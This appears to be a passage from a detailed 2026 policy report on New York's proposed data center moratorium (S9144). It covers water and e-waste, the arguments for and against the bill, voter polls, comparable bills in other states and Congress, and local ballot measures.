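Keeping servers longer sharply reduces waste in a growing industry, because the servers retired in a given year come from an earlier, smaller batch. Smith and colleagues' model implies that shipments of AI servers to US sites will grow from about 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030. With steady growth, operators would retire about 2.6 million servers in 2030 if they kept them for three years, or about 1.8 million if they kept them for five. Wang and colleagues found that one extra year of use could avoid 62 percent of the waste they projected.

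A waste company in the European Union reported that 81 percent of the mass of the retired servers it collected went to reuse or recycling, according to *Expert Assessment* (2025). Recyclers recover bulk metals more easily than the small amounts of valuable materials in chips, so much of the environmental impact of making new hardware can remain even when the recycling rate by weight is high.

### Which findings matter to a permit

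DEC generally requires a permit for any water system that can withdraw 100,000 gallons a day or more, and Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes that the agency is now reviewing whether its withdrawal rules suit data centers. If a site buys town water instead, the town has to know whether its system can supply the site on the hottest day of the year. The proposed cooling system and a limit on daily use matter far more to DEC's and the town's decisions than the bill's figure of 18.5 million households.

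According to the Great Lakes–St. Lawrence Regional Body, all the states and provinces in the Great Lakes basin must have a chance to comment on a proposal to consume more than 5 million gallons of the basin's water a day. Stream's forecast for STAMP is 0.4 percent of that amount.

Farmland loss matters when a town rezones a site or reviews its layout, because officials can ask for a smaller footprint or a different location. Tax effects matter more to the development agency deciding whether to grant exemptions. Electronic waste is the least useful of the three subjects for deciding on one building, because most of the harm occurs elsewhere and years later. A statewide reuse and recycling rule could address this waste without stopping construction, and could also cover existing data centers.

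## Reactions to the bill from February to May 2026

Most people who argued over S9144 accepted that New York needed new rules for data centers, but they disagreed about whether construction should stop while officials wrote the rules.

### The case for rules before construction

Krueger chairs the Senate Finance Committee, so the bill had an influential sponsor from the start (French, 2026, *New York Democrats propose sweeping pause on data center construction*). In her statement of February 6, she called the state "completely unprepared" for the data centers that developers wanted to build. She argued that a pause would give lawmakers time to adopt strong policies and would reduce the risk that an AI bubble would burst and leave utility customers to cover the costs.

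Kelles argued that New York's environmental laws work only if officials "take the time to understand cumulative impacts", which reviews of single projects can miss. Buffalo Niagara Waterkeeper (2026), a nonprofit whose territory has 1.2 million residents, told senators that these combined effects were "not yet fully understood or easily communicated to local decision makers". The League of Women Voters of New York State (2026) wanted DEC and the PSC to finish their studies and rules before anyone issued more permits.

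The argument for a pause is strongest for decisions that are expensive to reverse. Under S9144, the new cost orders and environmental regulations would have covered existing data centers too, so the state could have raised a site's charges or limited its noise after it opened. But no regulation could move a finished building off good farmland, and replacing a cooling system costs far more than choosing a different one at the design stage.

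Food & Water Watch organized the campaign for the bill. Its coalition grew from 50 groups in December 2025 to more than 100 by March 2, according to Food & Water Watch's *100+ New York Groups Call for Passage of Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), and to more than 150 by mid-May. The signatories of Food & Water Watch's (2026) letter to lawmakers include churches, Finger Lakes conservation groups, a council of Manhattan block associations and Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects. The number of groups is only a rough guide to public support, since a plant nursery on the list counts as much as a statewide organization.

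On May 13, more than 100 people rallied at the Capitol in Albany, then lobbied 50 legislative offices. Laurie Wheelock of the Public Utility Law Project, which represents low-income customers, warned that households could pay for infrastructure that serves some of the world's most profitable companies. Jessica Azulay of the Alliance for a Green Economy said proposals had "blindsided" communities.

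Gonzalez told the rally that 48 data centers in the queue would need 11 GW, as much as 11 million households use. The household comparison is reasonable if the sites run at about 80 percent of their maximum demand. But some of the 48 projects were other large electricity users rather than data centers, and NYISO expected developers to build only a fraction of the 48.

The campaign also sought support from businesses. Food & Water Watch's *Nearly 500 NY Small Businesses Back Statewide Moratorium on AI Data Centers* (2026) announced a May 21 letter whose signatories feared for their businesses, especially in tourist and farming areas.

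### Whether anyone argued from the risks of AI

A few supporters objected to AI itself, mainly because of its effect on jobs. In February, Katherine Jin, an organizer with the New York City Democratic Socialists of America, said technology companies were using the state's resources "to build an industry meant to replace human labor". After the legislature passed a one-year pause in June, NY Renews (2026), a climate coalition, said data centers "threaten our jobs" and do little for working people.

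Gonzalez's statements on S9144 concerned energy and the environment, and none of the supporters whom Food & Water Watch quoted in February or at the May rally mentioned people misusing AI or losing control of it. Gonzalez did call the issue "existential" in Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. AI researchers often use that word for threats to humanity's survival, but she used it while denying that the coming election had motivated lawmakers.

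A state moratorium would do little about either danger, because companies could train the same models elsewhere. A national pause, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, would affect AI development more directly.

Fear for jobs also divided organized labor. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reported that some members of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, depended on data centers for work, while others expected AI to take their jobs. In New York, the construction unions opposed a moratorium.

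### The business and union case against a moratorium

Twenty-one organizations opposed the bill on May 7 in a joint memo, which the Capital Region Chamber (2026) published. The signers included the Business Council of New York State, the Data Center Coalition (the industry's trade group), the Buffalo Niagara Partnership and the New York State Economic Development Council, which represents development officials. Some signers would profit directly from new data centers. National Grid would deliver power to them, Constellation owns nuclear plants that could supply it, and the contractors' associations represent companies that could build them.

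The signatories argued that data centers had not caused New York's problems with grid reliability and costs, and that blocking them would not solve those problems. NYISO's studies support the first claim, though large new loads could make the shortage worse. The signatories also argued that the sponsors had ignored how many services depend on data centers, including telemedicine, remote work, banking, and government.

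On household bills, the signatories wrote that large customers already pay, "directly or indirectly", for the local equipment they need, and that higher sales can lower rates by spreading fixed costs. State regulations do require customers to pay for new connections, and Wiser and colleagues' study supports the second point for average prices. But the signatories left out large customers' effect on wholesale and capacity prices, the source of the largest measured costs in PJM.

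They also cited the industry's record on efficiency, writing that data centers' electricity use rose only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018 while computing output rose 550 percent. That comparison ends before the AI boom, during which data centers' electricity use has grown much faster.

Alan Marzullo, who leads IBEW Local 43, an electrical workers' union in Central New York, opposed S9144-A and three related bills in *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*. He called cost shifting "a legitimate concern" but wanted the state to make data centers fund their own infrastructure and provide financial guarantees. He thought existing environmental reviews could address water use better than a ban that treated every location alike. He wrote that a moratorium would signal to investors that New York was "closed for business" and would encourage developers to rush projects through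 before it began.

Other construction unions took the same position. In early June, Gary LaBarbera, president of the state Building and Construction Trades Council, opposed even a one-year pause, according to Newsday (2026), though he welcomed the labor standards in the same bill. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reported that unions had helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

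The dispute did not split strictly by party. The bill's early Senate sponsors were all Democrats, but Krueger stressed that Republicans elsewhere were also pursuing moratoriums, as Walter-Warner reported in *New York lawmakers introduce data center development moratorium*. Dan Panico, the Republican supervisor of Brookhaven on Long Island, urged state lawmakers to support a regional approach to siting data centers while his town considered its own moratorium.

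### Jobs and tax revenue

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told S&P Global that over 169,880 jobs depended on data centers in 2023, when the industry generated $4.723 billion in taxes. He didn't specify the area these figures cover in his published statement. If he meant New York, which Walter-Warner says has more than 130 data centers, that is about 1,300 jobs per data center. Few data centers employ nearly that many people on site, so the total would have to include jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the shops where these workers spend their wages.

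Krueger said that data centers have "little to no positive impact on the local economy". Hochul and the PSC also questioned how many jobs they create, though less strongly. People disagree partly because some count construction work and others count permanent jobs. A project that employs 1,000 builders for three years and then 100 permanent staff for twenty would provide 3,000 years of construction work and 2,000 years of permanent work. A building union has good reason to want that project, even if it may disappoint a town that hopes for lasting employment.

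Neither the joint memo nor Marzullo's letter gives a job count for any New York project, so their warnings are hard to test. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance wrote that the industry pays blue-collar workers more than $200,000 a year, but did not say where or in which trades.

The Alliance's stronger argument was that investment is hard to win back once companies have built elsewhere. For example, the county's development agency expected $218.4 million in local revenue from the 250 MW version of the STAMP project. If the developer waited out a three-year delay, about $33 million of that would arrive later. If the developer left for good, the county would lose all of it unless another employer took the land.

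### Whether data centers would move to dirtier grids

Marzullo argued that a moratorium would push data centers to states that rely more on fossil fuels. Whether emissions would rise depends on how one counts them. The table compares a 200 MW site in upstate New York with an identical one in the PJM grid region, both at a load factor of 70 percent. It uses typical emissions of 1,000 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh for coal plants and 430 for gas plants.

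| Location | Assumed source of power | Carbon dioxide per year |
|---|---|---|
| Upstate New York | Average regional mix | 65,000 tons |
| PJM | Average regional mix | 410,000 tons |
| Upstate New York | Extra output, all from gas | 530,000 tons |
| PJM | Extra output, three-quarters gas and one-quarter coal | 700,000 tons |

Moving the site to PJM would raise its emissions by about a third, counting only the extra generation the site would require. Emissions would be six times as high based on each grid's average power mix, but that comparison is less useful because upstate hydroelectric and nuclear plants would run with or without the data center. The one-third estimate assumes that coal supplies a quarter of the extra power in PJM, a share chosen only for illustration. If gas plants supplied all the extra power in both places, the move would make almost no difference.

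The argument also assumes that every blocked data center would open elsewhere. Based on the extra-output figures in the table, total emissions would fall unless at least three-quarters of the blocked demand moved. A company that trains AI models might well move because it can choose among many states. One that serves New York's financial firms has more reason to stay close, because data takes longer to travel farther, so it might wait or expand an existing site instead.

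If data centers moved to the PJM electricity market, New Yorkers might avoid higher capacity prices, but PJM customers could pay more. Data centers have already raised costs there.

### Ordinary data centers and the 20 MW threshold

In May, Food & Water Watch described the bill as a pause on "hyperscale" construction, but the bill's 20 MW threshold would also have stopped some much smaller projects. DLA Piper pointed out that the definition includes buildings with many tenants. If 40 companies rented space in one building for their business records and websites, and each could draw 0.5 MW, the building would reach the threshold even if it had no AI chips.

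The harm to ordinary computing would still have been limited. A hospital or town government that needed a few megawatts could have built its own data center. Existing sites could have stayed open, and the exemption for modified permits in S9144-A would have allowed some expansion. The bill would have caused more trouble for companies planning a new shared building of 20 to 50 MW.

Raising the threshold would have exempted those buildings without weakening the bill much. The 48 large loads in NYISO's queue in January 2026 averaged about 230 MW. Even if 20 of them had been just under 50 MW, those 20 would have totaled less than 1 GW of the 11 GW requested. But sites of that size can matter locally, especially in New York City, where the grid has little spare capacity.

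The Taxpayers Protection Alliance also warned of higher costs for New York's consumers and businesses if they had to rely on data centers in other states. Many already use them, because cloud companies sell the same services nationwide. The moratorium would probably have little effect on prices unless other states restricted construction too.

### The governor's alternative

Hochul had announced her own plan, Energize NY Development, on January 13, more than three weeks before S9144. Large power users that brought few jobs or other benefits would have to generate their own electricity or pay more for power from the grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Tells Data Centers They Must Pay More for Power* (2026). The plan also promised businesses a faster and more predictable connection, and her office called the two aims a "dual mandate", the American Public Power Association reported.

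Three days later, officials were still working out the details, according to *Hochul targets data centers over cost concerns* (French, 2026). Food & Water Watch's *Gov. Hochul's Data Center and Nuclear Proposals* (2026) dismissed the plan as vague and called Hochul's energy proposals "dangerous and irresponsible".

The New York Public Service Commission (PSC) began work on the plan on February 12, six days after the senators introduced their bill. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026), which opened Case 26-E-0045, noted that more than 8.3 GW of new load had joined NYISO's queue in 2025. The commissioners wanted to connect large customers more quickly, but also to make data centers "bear the cost they impose on the electric system" and, if possible, to use the new demand to lower everyone's rates.

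The PSC already applied a "beneficiary pays" principle, under which a new customer pays for the grid upgrades that directly benefit it. Commissioners now wanted the principle to also protect households from the cost of supplying enough electricity. This went further than the joint memo, which treated the cost of local equipment as the main issue.

The order cites a 2018 New York precedent, in which the PSC allowed some town-run utilities upstate to adopt separate rates for cryptocurrency mines and data centers. These utilities receive a fixed amount of cheap hydropower. When a mine or data center arrives, they have to buy additional power at a higher price, and under a shared rate all customers cover the cost. For example, if a town gets 100,000 MWh of hydropower at $20 per MWh and a mine needs another 50,000 MWh at $60, the average price rises by two-thirds, to about $33. If the utility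 charges the mine $60 for its power, everyone else still pays $20.

The same approach is harder to apply to statewide wholesale prices. Commissioners also said data centers might be required to supply their own power or storage, cut their use when the grid was short of power, or sign long-term contracts. The NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs* describes terms outside New York that include a minimum bill based on 80 percent of the power a customer reserves. A company that reserved 200 MW would pay for at least 160 MW, even if it used only 50 MW.

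The PSC asked the public eight questions, including how to verify a developer's forecast before planners relied on it, how to divide costs, what rules would protect reliability and the state's climate goals, and how data centers could use their waste heat to warm other buildings. Initial comments were due on April 13 and replies on May 13. Participants included the New York State Reliability Council (2026), which sets reliability rules for the state's grid, and NYSEIA, a trade association for solar and storage companies.

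The joint memo's signatories suggested that the state use the PSC's proceedings for a broad review instead of passing S9144. But the PSC case was not a full substitute for the bill, because it began as a review of connections and costs, with no comparable study of farmland or water, and did not stop construction. The sponsors could support both, since S9144 would also have ordered the PSC to make data centers pay. Gonzalez was among the lawmakers who signaled support for the case, according to *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades*.

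By late May, Hochul was also considering a moratorium, and her July order led the PSC to widen the case. On September 17, the PSC found that its planned changes to connection and cost rules could significantly affect the environment, a finding that requires an environmental impact statement. It published a draft scope that covers water, farmland, noise and public health, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026). In October, Krueger, Kelles and 54 other legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings.

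The PSC's staff held a technical conference on October 28. Earthjustice complained in *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (readMedia, 2026) that presenters had assumed fossil fuels would power new data centers until 2035 to 2040. On November 16, Earthjustice asked for a second conference on renewable energy. By then the PSC had not adopted new cost rules. Its staff must publish a white paper with recommendations by February 12, 2027, unless the PSC extends the deadline. The order sets no date for a decision.

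The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could limit what the PSC decides. In June 2026, FERC issued orders to NYISO and other grid operators on how large loads connect, according to Barclay Damon's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Issues Show Cause Orders*. If FERC takes control of connections to high-voltage lines, the PSC may have to change its rules to fit FERC's.

### What New York voters thought

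Pollsters asked New Yorkers about data centers in June, July and August, but not about S9144's three-year moratorium. The first poll, Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026), surveyed 1,120 registered voters between June 17 and 23, after the legislature had passed a one-year pause. Newsday, a partner in the survey, reported that 46 percent thought the pause would be good for New York and 21 percent thought it would be bad. The other third were in the middle, didn't know or didn't answer.

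Republicans favored the pause by 40 to 27 percent and independents by 40 to 24, according to WSHU's *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026). Only among Democrats did a majority, 53 percent, support it. Many voters were undecided, and Don Levy, the institute's director, told Newsday that they "could be wooed".

A July poll tested options closer to Hochul's plan. Empire Center's *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026), from a free-market think tank in Albany, surveyed 600 likely voters. Forty-three percent would make data centers build their own power sources, and 16 percent would allow them partial use of the grid if they paid for local upgrades. The think tank presented this as majority support for data centers with conditions. But a third of respondents, including 57 percent of those aged 18 to 39, would not allow data centers at all, which is stricter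 than S9144. Respondents who want data centers to supply their own power could also favor a pause while the state writes the rules.

Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll of Likely New York State Voters* (2026) followed in August, after Hochul's order. Voters called a one-year moratorium on large new data centers the right decision by 52 to 25 percent, and Republicans again favored it by 40 to 27. The higher figure does not prove that support had grown since June, because the wording and the group surveyed had changed. In the same poll, 52 percent viewed AI unfavorably and 29 percent favorably. Levy had suggested in June that opinions about AI were behind the concerns about energy and water.

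## Moratorium bills in other states

Press reports in February 2026 listed New York as at least the sixth state with a data center moratorium bill that year, after Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia. OK Energy Today counted 12 states in March, in *Oklahoma is among 12 states considering data center bans* (2026), and the Rockefeller Institute counted 14 in June. According to Brown's *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (2026), no state had a moratorium in force until Hochul signed her order on July 14.

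### What became of the bills

The table updates the institute's June list, mainly using ION Analytics' *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate* (2026), which covers the bills up to mid-June. The institute's New York entry combined S9144 with the act the legislature passed in June, but the entry below covers only S9144.

| State | Bill | Majority in the legislature, early 2026 | Smallest site covered | Length | Outcome by December 2026 |
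|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HB 1059 | Republican | No size given | To December 2028 | Died without a floor vote |
| Maine | LD 307 | Democratic | 20 MW | To November 1, 2027 | Passed; governor vetoed it |
| Maryland | HB 120 | Democratic | No size given | No end date listed | Died without a floor vote |
| Michigan | HB 5594, HB 5595 | Split | No size given | To April 2027 | In committee in mid-June; session ends this month |
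| Minnesota | HF 4888, SF 4298 | Split | 100 MW | Until a state report, and at least to July 2027 | Died without a floor vote |
| New Hampshire | HB 1265 | Republican | No size given | One year | Died without a floor vote |
| New York | S9144, A10141 | Democratic | 20 MW | At least three years and ninety days | Stayed in committee |
| Oklahoma | SB 1488 | Republican | 100 MW | To November 2029 | Died without a floor vote |
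| Pennsylvania | HB 2533 | Split | 25 MW | Three years | Introduced by June; session ended in November |
| South Carolina | H 5526 | Republican | 5 MW | Until lawmakers adopt an oversight framework | Introduced by June; session over |
| South Dakota | SB 232 | Republican | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 | Died without a floor vote |
| Vermont | S.205 | Democratic | 100 MW | To July 2030 | Session ended without passage |
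| Virginia | HB 1515 | Democratic | 1 MW | Until the grid backlog clears, or July 2028 | Defeated |
| Wisconsin | SB 1061, AB 1099 | Republican | 100 MW | Until certain conditions are met | Died without a floor vote |

Other lists are slightly longer. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo for state lawmakers, cites a count of 15 states that includes Delaware. ION Analytics also found a bill in North Carolina and one in Missouri that applied only to St. Louis. Carrier Management reported that Georgia had a second bill, HB 1012, which would have stopped local permits only until March 1, 2027.

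Maine's bill was the only one on the list to pass both chambers. ION Analytics says Vermont's legislature also passed a moratorium, but the bill it refers to, H.727, would have regulated data centers without pausing them.

### Who sponsored the bills and why

Democrats led the early bills in Georgia, Vermont and Virginia, while most sponsors in Oklahoma and Maryland were Republicans. In *Maine's Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry*, the law firm McGuireWoods took the mix of parties as a sign that lawmakers' attitudes had changed permanently.

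Sponsors often belonged to the minority party, which gave their bills little chance. Ruwa Romman, a Democrat, for example, introduced HB 1012 in Georgia's Republican legislature. The Oklahoma bill died even though its sponsor, Senator Kendal Sacchieri, belonged to the Republican majority. Democratic majorities in Maryland and Virginia also declined to pass a moratorium.

Supporters in both parties wanted time to learn what data centers would do to their states. The bills in New Hampshire, New York, Oklahoma and Vermont all required state agencies to study the effects, according to States Newsroom.

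Climate policy mattered more in Democratic states. The New York sponsors argued that data center growth conflicted with the state's climate law, and Maine's bill required officials to consider the state's renewable energy and greenhouse gas goals. Republican legislatures focused on electricity bills and local control. South Dakota's lawmakers let the moratorium bill die but passed SB 135, which makes data centers cover the cost of serving them and bars the state from overriding local limits on construction. In South Carolina, the proposed pause would have lasted until the legislature adopted its own oversight rules.

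Opponents' reasons also differed. During the debate over Maine's bill, Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, argued that data centers were important for national security because "our enemies" would keep building them. The state's Democratic governor vetoed the bill but supported a moratorium in principle.

### Maine's moratorium and the town of Jay

LD 307 began as an outline with no detailed provisions. In March 2026 a committee replaced it with the text in the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, which lawmakers later amended again. It would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications for data centers with a load of 20 MW or more, or approving them, before November 1, 2027. S9144 barred agencies from issuing permits but not from receiving or reviewing applications.

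The bill would also have created a 14-member council of state officials and representatives of utilities, towns, tribes, labor and environmental groups. The council would have studied ways to protect the grid, ratepayers and the environment, and reported by February 1, 2027, leaving lawmakers nine months to act before the ban expired. Unlike S9144, the Maine bill had a fixed end date, so a late report could not have extended the moratorium.

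The House passed the bill 79–62 in mid-April and the Senate approved it 21–13, the Sun Journal reported. Governor Janet Mills had asked for an exemption for a data center at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay, a town in western Maine. Lawmakers rejected that amendment, according to Central Maine, and she vetoed the bill on April 24.

In a letter to the legislature, quoted in the Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, Mills called a moratorium "appropriate" and wrote that she would have signed the bill with the exemption. The mill had closed in 2023, when it made up about 22 percent of Jay's tax base. The $550 million project was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, or up to $5.5 million of investment per permanent job. Mills also wrote that the developers would avoid the harms the bill was meant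 to prevent by reusing the mill's buildings and its water and electrical infrastructure.

Melanie Sachs, the Democratic representative who sponsored LD 307, disputed much of this before the override vote on April 29. According to *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto* (Budion, 2026), Sachs had found that some of the permits were for an earlier project and that others had not been issued. She said her committee had asked for proof of the low water and energy use but received no details. Mills wrote that Jay had worked on the redevelopment for two years, but Sachs said town officials learned it involved a data center only after she introduced her bill.

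The House voted 72–65 to override the veto, 20 votes short of the required two-thirds. The bill had lost seven votes since it passed.

Later events gave some support to Sachs's doubts. Mills had cited letters from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce as evidence of local support. In July, O'Connor (2026) reported in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* that emails showed a developer had solicited letters to help her justify the veto. The letter writers may have supported the project anyway, but their letters were not spontaneous.

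The project was also less advanced than Mills had suggested. The owner of the mill site filed new permit applications in November to restart the project, according to *Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026). A day later Hannah Pingree, who had just won the election to succeed Mills, said that Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers, according to *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn't be data center 'testing ground'* (Valigra, 2026).

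Maine's lawmakers could have kept a pause on all other large data centers by exempting one project. New York's original S9144 also had no exemptions for individual projects, so a single popular proposal in a struggling town could have created the same problem there.

Mills did act on other parts of the bill. On the day of the veto she signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives. On the day the override failed, she created a 15-member advisory council by executive order. In early December a state panel recommended rules that would remove several more incentives developers often seek, according to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026).

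### Whether New York's bill was the strongest

In February, Food & Water Watch called S9144 the strongest data center moratorium bill in the country, though whether it was depends on how one compares the bills.

S9144's size threshold made it one of the weaker bills. Virginia's bill applied from 1 MW and South Carolina's from 5 MW, and the bills in Georgia, Maryland, Michigan and New Hampshire set no minimum. A 1 MW threshold in New York would have covered many more ordinary server buildings but added only a small share of the demand that worried the sponsors, because most of the power requested in the state's interconnection queue was for much larger sites.

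If Hochul had signed S9144 at the end of June 2026, permits could have resumed as early as late October 2029. Oklahoma's moratorium would have ended a few days later and Vermont's in July 2030, though both covered only sites of 100 MW or more. New York's could have ended later than all the others if DEC or the PSC had been late.

Several other bills had no firm end date. The end of South Carolina's pause depended on a future vote of the legislature, which might never have happened. In New York, it depended on two agencies finishing work the bill required, so permits were more likely to resume eventually.

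S9144 appears stronger than the Georgia, South Carolina and Virginia bills in the range of approvals it would have blocked. The Georgia and South Carolina bills restricted only local governments, and Virginia's paused final local approvals. New York's bound both state and local bodies and applied to pending applications. Its wider scope would have made less practical difference than it suggests, because a developer who can't get a local building permit can't build, whatever the state decides. Wisconsin's bill went further than New York's in one respect. The Rockefeller Institute notes that it would have prohibited data centers from operating, including existing ones.

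The best argument for Food & Water Watch's claim is that S9144 combined a long ban on almost all state and local permits with orders to write new environmental rules and make data centers pay their full costs. That made it one of the most demanding bills in the country, but several others were stricter on size or end date.

### Proposals in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium in December 2025. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill on March 25, 2026, and she introduced the House version on June 24 with nine Democratic cosponsors (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

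The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the physical parts of a data center in much the same words as S9144, but adds tests designed to single out AI. A site of any size would count if its operator used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site above 20 MW would also count if it could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, or if it cooled its equipment with liquid. Both features are typical of AI hardware, though other powerful computers have them too. A large site with ordinary air-cooled servers could avoid the federal ban but not New York's.

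For the sites it covers, the federal bill is stricter than S9144. It would stop construction and upgrades even where the developer already held every permit. The ban would end only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require the government to review AI products for safety before their release and ensure that workers share in the economic gains from AI. They would also have to prevent new data centers from raising electricity bills or receiving subsidies, and give affected communities the power to reject them.

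Unlike the New York sponsors, Sanders based his case largely on the dangers of AI. The bill's findings quote technology executives on job losses and cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Companies could not avoid a national ban by moving to another state, but they might build abroad, so the bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

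AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

Congress could also override state moratoriums. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft a federal law that would displace many state AI laws, but the order excluded state laws on data center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's review of grid connections is separate, since a developer with federal approval to connect would still need a building permit from the town.

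### What states passed instead

Most states that acted in 2026 regulated data centers while letting construction continue. According to ION Analytics, 16 states had enacted 30 data center laws by June 14. Ten of the laws mainly protected households from higher electricity costs, and another ten dealt with the grid and energy supply. Five dealt with water and the environment, and five with tax incentives.

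Several states where moratorium bills failed passed cost rules in the same session, among them Maryland, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia. The laws apply to very different sizes of data center:

| State | Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | SB 135 | 10 MW | Data centers repay all costs of serving them, even if they leave or use less power |
| Virginia | SB 253, HB 1393 | 25 MW | Regulators ensure that households don't subsidize large users |
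| Oklahoma | HB 2992 | 75 MW | Utilities set separate rates and sign contracts of at least ten years |
| Alabama | SB 270 | 150 MW | Contracts recover the added costs of service and benefit other customers |

A 50 MW data center would come under the rules in South Dakota and Virginia but not those in Oklahoma or Alabama. South Dakota's law also covers the costs left behind when a data center closes or cuts its power use. Oklahoma's ten-year contracts offer less protection because power lines last much longer.

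Florida and Tennessee went further in protecting other customers. Florida's SB 484 prohibits utilities from charging households and small businesses for costs associated with data centers, and preserves local governments' power to reject projects. Tennessee requires a utility to publish a written finding that data centers did not cause a rate increase before imposing the increase. Utilities may find it hard to make that finding honestly if data centers have raised wholesale prices, for the same reasons that S9144's cost orders would have been hard to write.

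New Jersey also chose regulation. On May 27, Governor Mikie Sherrill announced a framework that would require data centers to pay for their own grid upgrades, report their energy and water use, and hire union labor at prevailing wages, ION Analytics reported. The state enacted three data center laws in July.

Arizona suspended its data center tax credits for three years, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois announced a two-year pause on state incentives. These pauses were part of a wider move away from incentives. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11 percent of 473 recent bills would create or increase incentives, compared with 32 percent of the 308 bills Bernard had reviewed a year earlier. Withdrawing incentives doesn't stop a company that is willing to pay full taxes, but it can matter a great deal to a large project, as the exemptions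 sought for the STAMP data center suggest.

Vermont's H.727 was vetoed even though it did not include a moratorium. It would have covered data centers of 20 MW or more. According to the Vermont Office of Legislative Counsel's *H.727 (Vetoed). Data centers; utilities; energy; land use; reporting* (2026), each data center would have needed a contract that protected other customers from all the costs it added, including the cost of generating capacity. It would also have had to make minimum payments, provide collateral and use a closed-loop cooling system or one that needed a similar amount of water. The bill would have counted separate sites as one data center if they worked as a single operation, which would have closed the gap that S9144 left for companies with several smaller sites in different towns.

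The Vermont Senate passed the bill 26–3, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it on May 28. In his veto letter, printed in Vermont Business Magazine's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727*, he argued that existing permits and utility oversight were enough and worried that the bill would discourage other industries that use a lot of power, such as semiconductor manufacturing. The House vote to override him was 83–52, seven votes short. Robinson (2026) reported in *Gov. Scott vetoed state regulations on data centers* that Scott's natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, told Congress in September that she supported making data centers help pay for the water infrastructure they need. The Vermont bill had contained similar measures.

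Turner Lee and West argue for regulation in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The 2026 sessions give their argument some support, because legislatures passed cost laws within months and without a moratorium. But many of those laws leave the difficult work of setting rates to regulators, and construction can continue in the meantime. The laws also do little about the combined effects of many projects on land and water, which New York's sponsors wanted DEC to study first.

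### Local bans and the November elections

Towns and counties outside New York have had more success with moratoriums than state legislators. The Rockefeller Institute names Groton, Connecticut; Peculiar, Missouri; and Bangor, Maine, among the communities that have passed moratoriums or bans. After Maine's veto, towns including Wells, Eliot and Wiscasset adopted their own restrictions (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). A local ban can protect one town, but the developer may move to the next, with much the same effect on the grid and electricity prices.

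On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, the most on record according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). They favored limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and certain other developments. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 restrictive measures that passed and 13 measures favoring data centers that failed. The measures that passed included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. In Grove City, Ohio, any development that uses more than 20 MW now needs voters' approval.

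These lopsided results don't measure national opinion, because Ohio alone held 21 of the 41 votes and local measures usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. Nine of the 40 results were also nonbinding. Still, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports similar concerns about electricity costs and local control across the ten states, and voters in both Republican and Democratic states supported limits.

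The elections also changed several legislatures where moratorium bills had failed or stalled. Democrats took both chambers in New Hampshire and Wisconsin, the Michigan House and the Pennsylvania Senate from Republicans, and won control of the previously tied Minnesota House. They also gained a supermajority in New York's Senate. Sponsors in those states may find it easier to get a hearing in 2027, but Democratic majorities will not necessarily pass moratoriums, given the defeats in Maryland and Virginia.

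Representative Micaela Lara Cadena and other New Mexico lawmakers plan to propose a moratorium in 2027 (Davis, 2026, *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*). In Maine, Senator Nicole Grohoski and Senator-elect Sophie Warren, who both supported LD 307, have announced a new plan to regulate data centers. Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, backed stricter regulation in early December, but environmental justice groups there want construction to stop (Sundberg, 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

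## Proposed data centers and town moratoria in New York

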